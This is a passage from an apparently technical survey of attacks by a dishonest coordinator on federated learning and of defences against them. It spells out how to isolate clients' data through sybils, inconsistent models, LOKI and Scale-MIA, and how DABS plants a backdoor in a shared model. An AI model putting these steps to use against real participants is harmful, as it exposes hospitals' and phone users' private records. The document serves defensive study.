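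The variances of independent noise add, so the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of clients. With 100 participants, each client's share of the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma c / \sqrt{99}$, about a tenth of the intended total. If 99 of them are sybils that add no noise, only that tenth protects the one real client. With 1,000 participants, it would have about 3%. An isolated client therefore has less protection in a larger round, even though a larger round should be safer.

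Boenisch and colleagues tested the attack with $c = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and 100 participants. Some recovered CIFAR-10 images were recognisable straight away and others were mostly noise. The coordinator could improve the images because trap weights leak the same record through many neurons, in some cases about 70 out of 1,000. Each copy carries different noise, so averaging the copies removes much of it. The coordinator does not know which copies belong together, so it discards the noisiest, groups the rest by similarity and averages each group. For text, it looks up the real token closest to each noisy embedding, which recovered most film reviews.

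Even the full amount of noise in these tests was weak. By the standard formula for Gaussian noise, it would give an $\varepsilon$ of nearly 100 for a single round, far above the usual target of about 1. A system with $\sigma = 1$ would leave an isolated client with ten times as much noise as these tests did. The argument about missing shares still holds, but the pictures show what leaks from a system with a weak privacy guarantee.

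Noise also protects some records less than others. Clients clip the size of a whole layer's gradient, so a few neurons can keep very large gradients if the others are small. Boenisch and colleagues exploited this by adding an eleventh class to a ten-class model and connecting it strongly to only 10% of the trap neurons. Records that leaked through those neurons were much clearer, while the rest of the layer produced almost pure noise.

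The coordinator does not need to replace every other participant. Boenisch and colleagues varied the number of real clients in a test with 50 participants, each holding 20 images.

| Real clients, including the target | Target's images recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% |
| 5 | 63.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% |
| 20 | 25.0% |
| 30 | 13.3% |
| 40 | 0% |

(Their text gives 95% for a single real client, which does not match their own results table.)

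These figures assume that the coordinator reads only the sum. With ten real clients, 40 sybils and a threshold of 45 or lower, it could instead isolate the target completely by making contradictory claims about which clients had dropped out.

A minority of dishonest clients can also weaken the formal guarantee. Jiang and colleagues simulated 50 rounds with 70 of 700 clients in each. When 40% of the participants added no noise, a system designed for $\varepsilon = 6$ reached $\varepsilon = 11.8$, even though the standard deviation of the noise fell by only about 23%.

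### Checking identities at registration

Sybil clients are easy to create if anyone can register. The usual remedy is a public key infrastructure, a registry in which an authority ties each key to an identity. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) treats such a registry as enough to rule out simple sybil attacks. Boenisch and colleagues reply that the coordinator must behave honestly while the registry collects keys, since it could otherwise register its sybils too.

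The disagreement is about who runs the registry. If the coordinator runs it, a valid key does not prove that a separate person holds it. An outside authority can demand proof of identity. Jiang and colleagues give the example of Hongkong Post, which requires a personal identity document before it issues a certificate. They argue that registering millions of fake people under such rules would be prohibitively expensive.

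Identity checks also burden real users, who would have to identify themselves to an authority before their phones could help train a keyboard model. *Chu-ko-nu* includes anonymous authentication, which aims to let clients prove that they are registered without revealing who they are. But even a strict authority can't detect when a real person lends a phone to the coordinator, or when the coordinator has hacked a phone.

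### Letting clients draw lots

An identity check limits how many sybils enter the pool, but a small share of a large pool can still fill a round. If 1% of 100,000 clients collude, that makes 1,000 colluding clients, and a round may have only a few hundred places. Lotto stops the coordinator from choosing which clients join a round. It uses a *verifiable random function*, which turns a private key and a public input into a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct. Each combination of key and input has only one valid number.

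1. The coordinator announces the round number $r$ and the size of the population, $n$.
2. Each client applies the function to $r$ and gets a number $\beta$ between 0 and $m$.
3. If there are $s$ places, a client volunteers only if $\beta < \alpha s m / n$. The factor $\alpha$, usually 1.3, produces some spare volunteers.
4. The coordinator picks $s$ of the volunteers and sends all of them the list, with everyone's numbers and proofs.
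5. Each client checks every proof, signs the list and confirms that the others have signed the same one. If anything is wrong, it leaves.

The coordinator can still bias the selection slightly by removing only honest clients when it discards the spare volunteers. This raises the expected share of colluding clients by a factor of up to 1.3. It could gain more by understating the population size $n$, because more clients would then volunteer and it could reject more of them. Clients therefore refuse to join if $n$ is below a minimum they have set.

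Jiang and colleagues consider a population of 200,000 clients with 1,000 colluders and 200 places per round. A coordinator that chose freely could select only colluders. Under Lotto, the probability that colluders take more than 5% of the places is about 1.3 in ten million. In a simulated training run with distributed noise, $\varepsilon$ was 1.8 with Lotto, compared with 265 when the coordinator could choose the participants.

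The 189 sybils that Google researchers put into Gboard would achieve very little under this scheme. With a population of one million and 100 places per round, the coordinator could expect to get at most one sybil selected about every 40 rounds.

Lotto made rounds up to about 10% longer for the coordinator and added less than 1% to network traffic. Participants spent up to 40% longer on a round, because each client does its own draw and waits for the result. A version with less overhead lets the coordinator do the draw from public keys, but the coordinator could then calculate years in advance which rounds a given person would join.

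The assumptions are harder to meet than the overhead. Clients need a realistic estimate of the population's size, which a phone has no obvious way to learn except from the coordinator. They also have to trust the key authority, which generates the private keys for the draw because a sybil that made its own could try thousands until one won a place. But an authority that colluded with the coordinator could choose winning keys for the coordinator's sybils.

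Lotto also keeps the share of sybils in a round close to their share of registered clients. If 90% of registered clients are fake, about 90% of the participants will be too, so Lotto complements an identity check but cannot replace one.

Some coordinators prefer clients with fast phones or useful data. Lotto lets them exclude the least useful clients before the draw, but a dishonest coordinator would exclude honest clients instead. If 5% of the population colludes and the coordinator may exclude 75%, colluders can make up 20% of the remaining clients.

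### Comparing different groups

A coordinator may be able to isolate a client without any fake registrations. If it sends the weight 0 to all three clinics, the sum is −560. If it then sends 0 to only B and C, the sum is −540. The difference, −20, is clinic A's contribution.

Pasquini and colleagues describe a general version by Lam and colleagues (2021), which separates individual updates using the sums from many rounds. The coordinator has to keep sending the same weights and know who took part in each round. Clients also have to train on the same data each round, so the method does not work if they pick random batches or take part only once. Hospitals with fixed datasets are more exposed. Choosing participants by lot would not necessarily protect them, because the attack can still use the changes in the group between rounds. However, a hospital could notice that it keeps receiving the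 same weights, and the shared model would not improve during the attack.

### Making the other updates vanish

In *model inconsistency*, the coordinator sends different weights to different clients in the same round. Pasquini and colleagues showed that this can isolate one client among any number of honest ones, even if the secure aggregation protocol is perfect. The protocol hides each client's input, but the coordinator influences that input through the weights it sends.

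Their first attack, *gradient suppression*, relies on a known problem with ReLU neurons. If the coordinator sets a neuron's weights to 0 and its bias to −1, the output is 0 for every record, and a small change in the weights or the bias leaves it at 0. The gradient for that neuron is therefore zero too. The coordinator disables a whole layer in this way, sends the disabled model to everyone except the target, and receives

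$$0 + \dots + 0 + g_{\text{target}} + 0 + \dots + 0 = g_{\text{target}}.$$

With FedAvg, the other clients return the disabled weights unchanged, and the coordinator subtracts those weights from the sum. The only part it usually cannot suppress is the last layer's biases, which are a tiny share of a large network's parameters. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, gradient inversion still worked when these biases were ignored.

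The target receives the correct weights, so it cannot detect the attack and depends on the other clients to check their gradients. Those gradients are all zero, which almost never happens in honest training. If the other clients then refuse to take part in the aggregation, too few clients remain to reach the threshold, and the coordinator cannot unmask the target's update.

*Canary gradients* are much less conspicuous. The coordinator uses them to learn whether the target's batch contains a particular record, such as one photograph. It trains the target's model on similar images so that two chosen weights, in a normalisation layer near the end, receive a gradient only if that photograph is present. In everyone else's model, it sets those two weights to zero, which stops their gradients. The other gradients are summed across clients as usual, but the gradients for the two chosen weights come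 from the target alone.

Pasquini and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20, where two weights are about 0.0007% of the network, using six combinations of private and auxiliary image collections. The attack was about 99% accurate with batches of up to 128 images, and its accuracy never fell below 96%. It always detected the photograph when it was present, but similar pictures sometimes caused false detections.

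The attack is better at confirming a strong suspicion about one client than at searching many clients for the photograph. The tests used equal numbers of batches with and without the photograph, so 99% accuracy with no misses means a false alarm in about 2% of the batches without it. If the coordinator checked 1,000 clients and only one had the photograph, about one alarm in 21 would be correct.

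Distributed noise protects better here than it does against sybils. Boenisch and colleagues note that honest clients still add their shares of noise even when their gradients are zero, so the sum carries the full amount. Pasquini and colleagues respond that any information that survives the noise still comes from one known person. Both are right, because the noise limits how much the coordinator learns about the target, but aggregation with other clients' updates no longer hides whose data it is.

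### Making sure that everyone has the same model

The direct defence against model inconsistency is to check that all clients received the same weights. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* recommends this check and lists the attack as a current risk in healthcare. Clients cannot compare weights with each other directly, so Pasquini and colleagues propose two methods for checking.

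In the simpler one, each client calculates a hash of its weights, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. The client signs the hash and sends it to the others through the coordinator. The coordinator can't alter a signed hash without the client's private key, so the clients will see any difference. This usually adds a round of messages, during which some phones may drop out.

The other method needs no additional messages. Clients derive each pairwise mask from both their shared secret and the weights they received:

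$$p_{i,j} = F(s_{i,j},\, \Theta).$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the secret, $\Theta$ the weights and $F$ a function whose outputs look random. If clinics A and B receive the same weights, both calculate a mask of 300, which cancels when A adds it and B subtracts it. If they receive different weights, A might add 300 while B subtracts 811, and the coordinator gets a meaningless total even if the clients don't detect the attack.

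Both methods require clients to know one another's genuine public keys, and both rule out some legitimate designs. One is asynchronous training, in which clients work at different speeds and send updates based on different versions of the model. Another is giving weaker phones smaller models. Pasquini and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for asynchronous training.

### LOKI: a separate place for each client

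*LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses model inconsistency to attack every client at once. Secure aggregation adds updates position by position, so the coordinator gives each client a different position. Suppose the clinics' model has three weights, and the coordinator alters each copy so that A's data affect only the first weight, B's only the second and C's only the third. The clinics then return (−20, 0, 0), (0, −120, 0) and (0, 0, −420). The sum is (−20, −120, −420), from which the coordinator can read each clinic's value.

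LOKI does this with images. The coordinator inserts a convolutional layer at the front of the network, followed by two fully connected layers that sort the images into bins. In each client's copy, only three filters pass the image through, one for each colour, and the rest output zero. Each client has a different set of three filters, so its images produce gradients in a separate part of the next layer.

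The coordinator can no longer divide by the bias gradient as usual, because all the clients share the same biases. Zhao and colleagues found that this division is unnecessary because the bias gradient only sets the overall brightness. The coordinator can instead rescale each image until its brightest value is 1. The resulting image may be too bright but is otherwise intact.

In the main test, 100 clients each trained on 64 images for five local epochs, in batches of eight. LOKI recovered the following shares of the 6,400 images from a single summed update.

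| Dataset | LOKI | Binning combined with gradient suppression |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 82.66% | 0.78% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 81.28% | 0.77% |
| MNIST | 76.67% | 0.77% |

The comparison attack reaches only one client per round, so it could recover at most 1%. Ordinary binning, without gradient suppression, also fails in large groups under FedAvg. It recovered 7.57% of the images with 15 clients and 0.95% with 30, because the layer needs so many closely spaced thresholds that rounding errors erase the updates.

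Training for several local steps weakens many other attacks but can help LOKI. With suitable scaling, the first image to activate a neuron changes its weights so much that later images no longer activate it, so the first image stays readable. This raised recovery from 72.59% to 85.47% in one test. The coordinator also doesn't need to know the brightness of the clients' images in advance, because it can adjust its thresholds after a round. When each of 100 clients held scans from a single class, adjusting after one round let it recover about 62% more images in the next.

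LOKI's main weakness is its size. For 100 clients with 64 small images each, the inserted layers contain about 80 million weights, roughly three times as many as the ResNet-50 they were attached to. Most are zero and would compress well, but a client that knows the agreed architecture would notice the extra layers immediately. For this reason, Carletti and colleagues class LOKI among the attacks that clients can easily detect. Zhao and colleagues argue that the coordinator could hide the attack in a network's existing layers and that phones lack the computing power to check. However, the network would need suitable layers that are large enough, and comparing a list of layers takes almost no computing power.

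Requiring the same model for everyone weakens LOKI but does not stop it. In a version of the attack that used identical models, the coordinator recovered slightly fewer images and could no longer tell whose they were. The inserted layers also had to be twice as large.

Noise protects better against LOKI when more clients take part. In a test on a single client, image recovery stopped only when the noise had a standard deviation of 5, which Zhao and colleagues say would destroy the model's accuracy. Under secure aggregation, every client's noise is added to the whole sum, while each image occupies only one part of it. If 10,000 clients each added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the total noise would also have a standard deviation of 5. Sybils that add no noise would remove this protection as well.

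### Scale-MIA: one doctored model for everyone

In *Scale-MIA* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the coordinator avoids both of LOKI's obvious signs by sending every client the same weights and leaving the architecture unchanged. The three-step attack uses two fully connected layers that many image classifiers already have near the end, and recovers features there instead of images.

1. The coordinator uses auxiliary images to train an *autoencoder*. One half, the encoder, turns an image into a list of features, and the other half, the decoder, turns the features back into an image. The encoder has the same architecture as the early part of the shared model.
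2. It copies the encoder's weights into the shared model and sets the fully connected layers to sort the feature lists into bins by their average value.
3. It sends this model to all clients, recovers the feature lists from the summed update by division, and runs them through the decoder.

The main tests used eight clients and a layer of 1,024 neurons. Shi and colleagues counted an image as recovered if its typical pixel error was below about 13% of the full range. The last column of the table shows how many images should be alone in their bins, according to the binning formula.

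| CIFAR-10 images in the sum | Recovered, one local step | Recovered, five local steps | Expected to be alone in a bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 93.3% | 91.2% | 94.0% |
| 128 | 89.9% | 84.1% | 88.3% |
| 256 | 84.6% | 80.1% | 77.9% |
| 512 | 71.3% | 64.0% | 60.7% |
| 1,024 | 48.4% | 45.1% | 36.8% |

For large batches, the attack seems to do better than the formula allows. Some images that shared a bin probably passed the test because one of them dominated the blend. The true rate of clean recoveries may therefore be closer to the values in the last column.

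Scale-MIA's success depends on the total number of images, however many clients they come from. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of clients from 5 to 30, recovery of 300 images hardly changed. But a large enough total defeats the attack. With the 6,400 images from LOKI's main test, only 0.2% would be alone in a bin if there were 1,024 bins, or 21% if there were 4,096. Requiring a minimum number of honest clients is therefore a defence against Scale-MIA, provided each contributes enough data. It increases communication per round, and small groups of hospitals cannot use it.

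The coordinator needs suitable auxiliary images, though not many. The attack still worked well with 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set. In another test, the coordinator had only pictures of monarch butterflies. It recovered 79% of a batch of 256 pictures of sulphur butterflies, but only 47% of a batch of frog pictures.

Scale-MIA had no lasting effect on the shared model. After 50 rounds, accuracy was 72.98% without an attack, 73.54% with an attack in the first round and 73.01% with attacks in the first five. Training was slower at the start of the attacked runs, but unlucky starting weights could also cause this in an honest run.

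Shi and colleagues report that differential privacy barely reduced recovery. With 64 images, the recovery rate fell from 93.3% to 92.5% at $\varepsilon = 1$. This result needs confirmation, because image quality was almost the same at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 5$, although $\varepsilon = 1$ should require much more noise.

The attack also requires two consecutive fully connected layers, and some ResNets and vision transformers have only one. It does not reveal which client an image came from, although the image itself may. To learn the source, the coordinator could first isolate one client with sybils or model inconsistency.

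Proving that all clients have the same model does not help here, because they do have the same model, so the client has to inspect the weights. Shi and colleagues describe their attack as harder to detect than earlier ones, but Carletti and colleagues' client-side detector detected it in every run.

### Combining the defences

Each defence covers a different part of the problem:

| Defence | False dropout claims | Round full of sybils | Different weights for different clients | Same doctored weights for all |
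|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation with a high threshold | Stops them up to the collusion limit | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Identity checks with Lotto | Keep colluders below the limit | Make it very unlikely | No effect | No effect |
| Masks that depend on the weights | No effect | No effect | Stop it | No effect |
| Inspection of the model by clients | No effect | Helps only if the weights are doctored | Exposes disabled models and LOKI's extra layers; untested on canary gradients | Caught Scale-MIA in every run |

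A system for phones could combine all four. Lotto adds little to the length of a round, and masks that depend on the weights add no messages. It is harder to provide an authority, independent of the coordinator, that vouches for the clients' keys. Without one, the coordinator could register as many sybils as it liked, and they would pass every check that Lotto makes.

Hospitals are in a better position because they know their partners and can exchange keys directly. They can also all take part in every round, so the coordinator has no selection to manipulate. But in a small group, each member's values are hidden among those of fewer honest partners. If clinics B and C share their values with the coordinator, it can subtract −120 and −420 from the total of −560 and learn clinic A's −20, even though all three clinics are real and every key is genuine.

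## False aggregates and planted behaviour

Secure aggregation hides clinic A's value from the coordinator but does not make the coordinator report the correct sum. A coordinator with no interest in anyone's records can still corrupt the shared model by leaving clients out, weighting them wrongly, reusing an old sum, handing out a worse model than the one it keeps, or adding a backdoor.

Qin, Yang and Tang (2026), in *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, suggest why a coordinator might cheat. When organisations train a model together, the coordinator is often a hired third party with no long-term stake in it. It might skip updates to save computation, or sabotage one hospital's updates to favour a rival. Saving computation is a more plausible motive when the updates are encrypted, because adding up unencrypted updates takes very little. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning from Partial Decryption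 Verifiable Threshold Multi-Client Functional Encryption* (2025) considers aggregators that return random values to avoid the heavier computation on encrypted updates.

### A wrong average that looks right

Suppose the lengths of stay at each clinic have a standard deviation of 2 days. The table shows where the one-weight model settles if the coordinator applies the same rule in every round, and the model's typical (root-mean-square) error in days.

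| What the coordinator does | Final weight | Error, all patients | Error, clinic A | Error, clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages correctly | 5.6 | 2.69 | 4.12 | 2.44 |
| Leaves out clinic A | 6.0 | 2.72 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| Counts clinic C twice | 6.1 | 2.74 | 4.58 | 2.18 |

The overall error rises by only 1% to 2%, which an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss. Clinic A's error rises by 9% to 11%, while clinic C's falls by a similar amount. Clinic A can see that the model fits its patients poorly, but it also fit them poorly under honest training.

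The two false averages are no easier to detect from a single round. Clinic A cannot recompute the correct first-round weight of 2.8, so the false values of 3.0 and 3.1 look just as plausible.

Xie and colleagues describe a similar attack in which a client greatly overstates how many records it holds so that its update dominates the average. A coordinator that calculates the average can choose each update's weight without a false record count.

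Reusing an old sum can even look like progress. The clinics' first sum, −560, moves the weight from 0 to 2.8. If the coordinator reuses it in the second round, the weight moves to 5.6, which happens to be the best value, instead of 4.2. Only a third use, which moves the weight to 8.4, does obvious damage.

Secure aggregation removes some of these options. A coordinator that sees only masked values cannot double clinic C's contribution, because the masks would no longer cancel. But it can leave out clinic A by claiming that A has dropped out, and it can add anything it likes to the finished sum.

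The coordinator can also keep the correct model and give the clients a worse one. This is easiest after the last round, when it no longer needs updates based on the model it hands out. If every client receives the same inferior model, they cannot detect the fraud by comparing copies.

### Backdoors added by the coordinator

Experiments in which the coordinator itself plants a backdoor in federated learning appear to be rare. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the one in *DABS* as the first. A coordinator had altered the global model earlier, but for a benign purpose. In WAFFLE (2021), which Qin and colleagues cite, the server retrains the model on a secret set of examples to leave a watermark that proves ownership.

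The DABS attack works as follows.

1. The coordinator trains a very narrow network $\hat f$, one neuron wide, on public images without labels. The network learns to output a large value $a$ when an image contains the trigger and 0 when it does not:

$$\min_{\hat w} \sum_x \hat f(\hat w; x)^2 + \lambda\big(\hat f(\hat w; T(x)) - a\big)^2,$$

where $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger added and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals.

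2. It trains the shared model honestly until the model stops changing much.
3. It overwrites a thin strip of the shared model with the narrow network, so that the trigger produces the label it wants.
4. It sends the altered model to the clients and repeats the replacement every ten rounds.

Sun and colleagues tested this attack on VGG-16, an image network, with 100 clients that held CIFAR-10 photographs. The public images came from Tiny ImageNet, and the trigger was a white patch. They compared the attack against a single replacement at the end of training and against attacks by one dishonest client.

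| Attack | Trigger works, similar client data | Accuracy lost (points) | Trigger works, uneven client data | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator, every ten rounds | 100% | 0.42 | 100% | 0.17 |
| Coordinator, once at the end | 96.84% | 3.29 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Client that alters its weights | 99.92% | 0.93 | 84.08% | 3.28 |
| Client that poisons its data | 100% | 1.75 | 0.02% | 5.98 |

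With a logo as the trigger, the coordinator's repeated attack still worked more than 99.7% of the time, while both client attacks worked less than 14% of the time. Averaging with honest updates weakens a dishonest client's update, but the coordinator edits the average directly.

Repeating the attack reduces accuracy less than the single replacement does, probably because honest training between replacements lets the clients repair the damage around the planted neurons. Sun and colleagues call the accuracy loss from the single replacement unacceptable, but this is true only when clients hold similar data.

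They also conclude that the attack is hard to detect, but they did not test a detector. WADM, which compares each neuron's weights with those from the previous round, would be a natural one to try.

### Why robust averaging does not help

Most research on poisoned models assumes the attacker is a client. The usual defence is *robust averaging*, which limits the influence of unusual updates. For example, the coordinator can take the median instead of the mean, or discard updates far from the rest.

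Robust aggregation rules protect an honest coordinator from dishonest clients. *FAROS* (2026), a recent defence against backdoors, assumes that the attacker cannot interfere with the server's aggregation. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) point out that the other common defences also depend on someone carrying them out honestly. A dishonest coordinator can announce a robust rule and ignore it, or run it and then add a backdoor to the result.

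Robust averaging can give the coordinator an excuse to exclude a client. Clinic A's gradient of −2 is the furthest from the average of −5.6, so the coordinator can call it an outlier. Robust averaging also normally requires the coordinator to see each update separately, which removes the protection of secure aggregation.

### Checking the sum

*Verifiable aggregation* lets clients check the coordinator's arithmetic without seeing one another's updates. A round typically has four steps.

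1. Each client publishes a signed *commitment* to its update, a value that fixes the update without revealing it.
2. The list of commitments closes.
3. The coordinator publishes the sum, with a proof if the method requires one.
4. Each client checks the sum against the commitments and rejects the round if they disagree.

The order matters because accomplices of the coordinator who committed after seeing the honest clients' total could choose values to produce any sum they wanted.

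The simplest check uses a *homomorphic hash*, a short fingerprint whose values add up in the same way as the updates:

$$H(x) + H(y) = H(x + y).$$

A toy version of the hash multiplies each number by 37 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. Without their minus signs, the clinics' values of 20, 120 and 420 have the hashes 33, 97 and 87. These add up to 217, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 101. The correct total, 560, also has the hash 15. If the coordinator leaves out clinic A and reports 540, the hash is 83, and every clinic can see that the sum is false. A coordinator could easily cheat this toy version, because 661 also has the hash 15. In a real scheme, finding a second total with the same hash is computationally infeasible.

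VerifyNet and VeriFL, two early systems from 2020, combine such hashes with masked updates. *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in “VeriFL”* (Guo, 2022) explains and repairs a flaw in VeriFL. The same update always has the same hash, so an attacker who knows an update has only a few possible values can hash each one and look for a match. If clinic A's average stay were a whole number between 1 and 14 days, 14 attempts would reveal it.

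In the repaired version, clients hash their masked updates instead. In each round, they jointly remove the masks from the sum. They check the hashes later, for a batch of rounds at once, so they may train on a false sum for a while before they find out. The guarantee holds as long as the number of dishonest clients stays below $2t - s$, the same limit as for false dropout claims. Guo's definition of security also covers a server that gives the correct sum to some clients and a false one to others, whose checks then fail.

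LightVeriFL, a later system, also checks several rounds in one batch to save work, but it is still slow for large models. Qin and colleagues measured 39 seconds of extra work per round for ResNet-20 (about 0.3 million weights) and 32 minutes for ResNet-18 (about 11 million).

In *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025), each client signs its update with its own private key, and the coordinator adds the signatures together. The combined signature is valid only for the true sum of the updates and the listed clients.

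For a model with a million weights, signing took a client 2.8 seconds and checking took 0.01 seconds. Combining signatures took the coordinator about 2 milliseconds for 100 clients and 15 milliseconds for 1,000. These figures exclude the cost of secure aggregation, and the tests ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors. The scheme also needs a public list of keys and a trusted party to set it up.

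Cryptographic methods work with whole numbers, so clients have to round their weights. In Bottoni and colleagues' tests, rounding to four decimal places had no noticeable effect on accuracy, but rounding to two reduced it from 79% to 10% on CIFAR images.

### Proving a more complicated calculation

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *zkFL*, apply one to the sum. Client $i$ commits to its update $w_i$ with a random number $s_i$:

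$$C_i = g^{w_i} h^{s_i},$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public. Multiplying the commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the updates. The client sends $w_i$, $s_i$ and its signed commitment to the coordinator, which proves that the commitments match the updates, that the signatures are genuine and that the published model is the sum.

zkFL is slow. Each client needed 10 to 20 minutes to calculate its commitments for ResNet-18. For ResNet-50, with 23.5 million weights, the coordinator needed about 55 minutes to produce the proof, and checking it took about 27 minutes. That is a lot of checking per round for a phone, though Wang and colleagues call zkFL practical because checking is faster than proving.

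They also suggest letting the computers that maintain a blockchain check the proof. Clients would then have to wait for the blockchain to confirm the result, which takes about 15 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on Bitcoin. Over 500 rounds, waiting for Bitcoin would add three weeks.

Clients may not need a zero-knowledge proof to check a plain sum. If the coordinator published the total of the random numbers $s_i$ alongside the sum, clients could multiply the commitments and check the result themselves. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when outsiders must check a sum they are not allowed to see, or when the aggregation rule involves more than addition.

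Lesaignoux and colleagues present a robust aggregation rule whose execution can be proved. The coordinator compares the direction of each update with that of the sum of all updates, excludes updates whose similarity to the sum is below a public threshold, and averages the rest. The proof covers all three steps. Under six attacks by dishonest clients, the rule lost 2.7 points of accuracy on average. An earlier rule by the same group lost 1.8 points, but proving its execution is impractical.

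The table compares the costs of the different methods. The tests ran on different machines, and the last two rows are estimates.

| Method | Weights in the model | Clients | Preparing the proof | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightVeriFL | 0.3 million | Not given | 38 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| LightVeriFL | 11 million | Not given | 31 minutes | 72 seconds |
| Signatures that add up | 1 million | Up to 1,000 | 2.8 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
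| zkFL | 23.5 million | Up to 32 | 55 minutes, plus commitments | About 27 minutes |
| Proof of a robust rule | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Proof of a robust rule | 1 million | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

The proof of the robust rule also hides which clients the coordinator excluded, even from those clients. This makes it harder for attackers to learn how to stay just above the threshold. But a hospital with unusual patients could lose its influence on the model in every round and never find out, even if the coordinator follows the rule.

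### A test without cryptography

Qin and colleagues propose a check with much less overhead, in which clients use backdoors to catch a dishonest coordinator. In each round, one secretly chosen client trains a small backdoor into its update, such as making the model answer "bird" when an image contains a coloured patch. If the new global model responds to the patch, the coordinator must have included the update. Later training erases the backdoor.

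In tests on three image datasets, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time when the coordinator included the update and about 10% of the time when it did not. The check took about one second per round for ResNet-18. If the coordinator leaves out a share $\rho$ of the clients in each of $k$ rounds, the probability of detection is

$$1 - (1-\rho)^k.$$

If the coordinator leaves out a tenth of the clients each round, the chance of detecting it exceeds 99.99% after 100 rounds. However, a coordinator that cheats in only five rounds has a 59% chance of escaping detection. The test may also miss smaller changes, such as a slightly reduced weight, and it does not check for anything the coordinator has added.

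The coordinator may also be able to exploit the schedule. Each client checks at a fixed interval and then announces whether it accepts the result. If the announcement identifies the client, the coordinator knows when that client will next check and can safely leave it out until then.

### What a valid proof establishes

In *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026), a valid proof shows that the coordinator used every update in the recorded set exactly once, with the agreed weights, and applied the agreed rules to produce the new model. This rules out reweighting updates, replaying old ones and adding a backdoor after averaging.

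It also exposes many of the doctored models used to steal data, including trap weights sent mid-training, because a client can reject any weights that differ from the proven result. A client that joins late would also need a trustworthy record of the previous model.

The guarantee covers only recorded updates. George and colleagues note that a coordinator could drop an update before recording it, and suggest a public log that nobody can edit. Lesaignoux and colleagues build their system around such a log, and anyone checking the proof also checks that it includes every valid submission made before the deadline.

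Sybil clients can submit valid updates too. If the coordinator registers a fictitious clinic D with 40 patients and an average stay of 9 days, the correct average for all four clinics is about 6.6 days, and the proof is valid. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) adds signed evidence of whose updates the coordinator included, but it assumes honest registration. A proven robust aggregation rule could limit the influence of a few sybils, but not of a majority.

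A proof that the average was computed correctly also does not cover the starting model. A coordinator can plant a backdoor in a pretrained model before the first round and still compute every later sum correctly. It can also send trap weights or a Scale-MIA model as the starting point, because both attacks need only one round.

A proof also does not limit what the coordinator does in private. zkFL and the robust rule both give it every update unmasked, so it could publish a valid proof in each round and still run TIGER on the updates to recover the clients' text.

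## Noise, sealed hardware and divided trust

To stop a coordinator from secretly studying their updates, clients can add noise to them, encrypt them for hardware the coordinator cannot look inside, or divide them among several parties. These defences don't require the client to recognise an attack, so they can work even when every message looks normal.

### Clipping and noise

Suppose nine of clinic A's ten patients stayed 1 day and the tenth stayed 11, which gives the average of 2. At $w = 0$, their gradients are nine −1s and one −11. The clinic first *clips* the gradients, shrinking any whose magnitude exceeds a limit $c$ down to that limit. With $c = 5$, the long-stay patient's gradient becomes −5 and the sum becomes −14 instead of −20. Adding or removing one patient can now change the sum by at most 5.

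The clinic then adds random noise. The standard formula for Gaussian noise gives the standard deviation it needs:

$$s = \frac{c\,\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this is about 24. If the noise is +17, the clinic sends 3. Without the long-stay patient, the clipped sum would have been −9, and noise of +12 would have produced the same 3. Both noise values are ordinary at this scale, so the coordinator learns very little about whether that patient exists.

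This guarantee holds whatever weights the coordinator sends. A doctored model can make one patient's gradient a thousand times larger than the others, but the clinic still clips it to 5 and adds the same noise. The coordinator also cannot remove the noise through its own computation, even with an attack invented years later.

But the guarantee covers only a single round. A coordinator that sent the same weights 100 times could average the replies and cut the noise to a tenth, so the clinic has to set a privacy budget for the whole of training and stop when it runs out. The guarantee also protects each patient individually, not the clinic as a whole. With 1,000 patients, noise of 24 on the sum is only 0.024 on the average, so the coordinator would learn the clinic's clipped average almost exactly. A phone's records all belong to one person, so the phone has to clip and add noise to its update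 as a whole.

Clients also have to trust their own software to add the noise, even if the coordinator's company wrote it.

The guarantee does not cover PCAT's theft of the client's function, because the coordinator can imitate the client's layers without learning about any particular record. Gradient noise therefore did little to stop it in Gao and Zhang's tests. Noise on the activations could in principle protect each record. But a split-learning client sends each record's activations separately, so the noise would have to make any two patients' activations almost indistinguishable. That much noise would also remove most of the information the coordinator's layers need to learn the task.

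### When the coordinator adds the noise

If 1,000 clients each add enough noise to protect themselves, the noise in the sum is about 32 times (the square root of 1,000) what a single trusted party would need to add. Letting the coordinator add the noise would therefore require much less of it, but the clients would have to trust the coordinator.

This protects clients from people who see only the finished model, but not from the coordinator, which receives clinic A's exact −20 before adding noise. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) states that this arrangement depends on the service provider applying the noise correctly and using only the noisy results.

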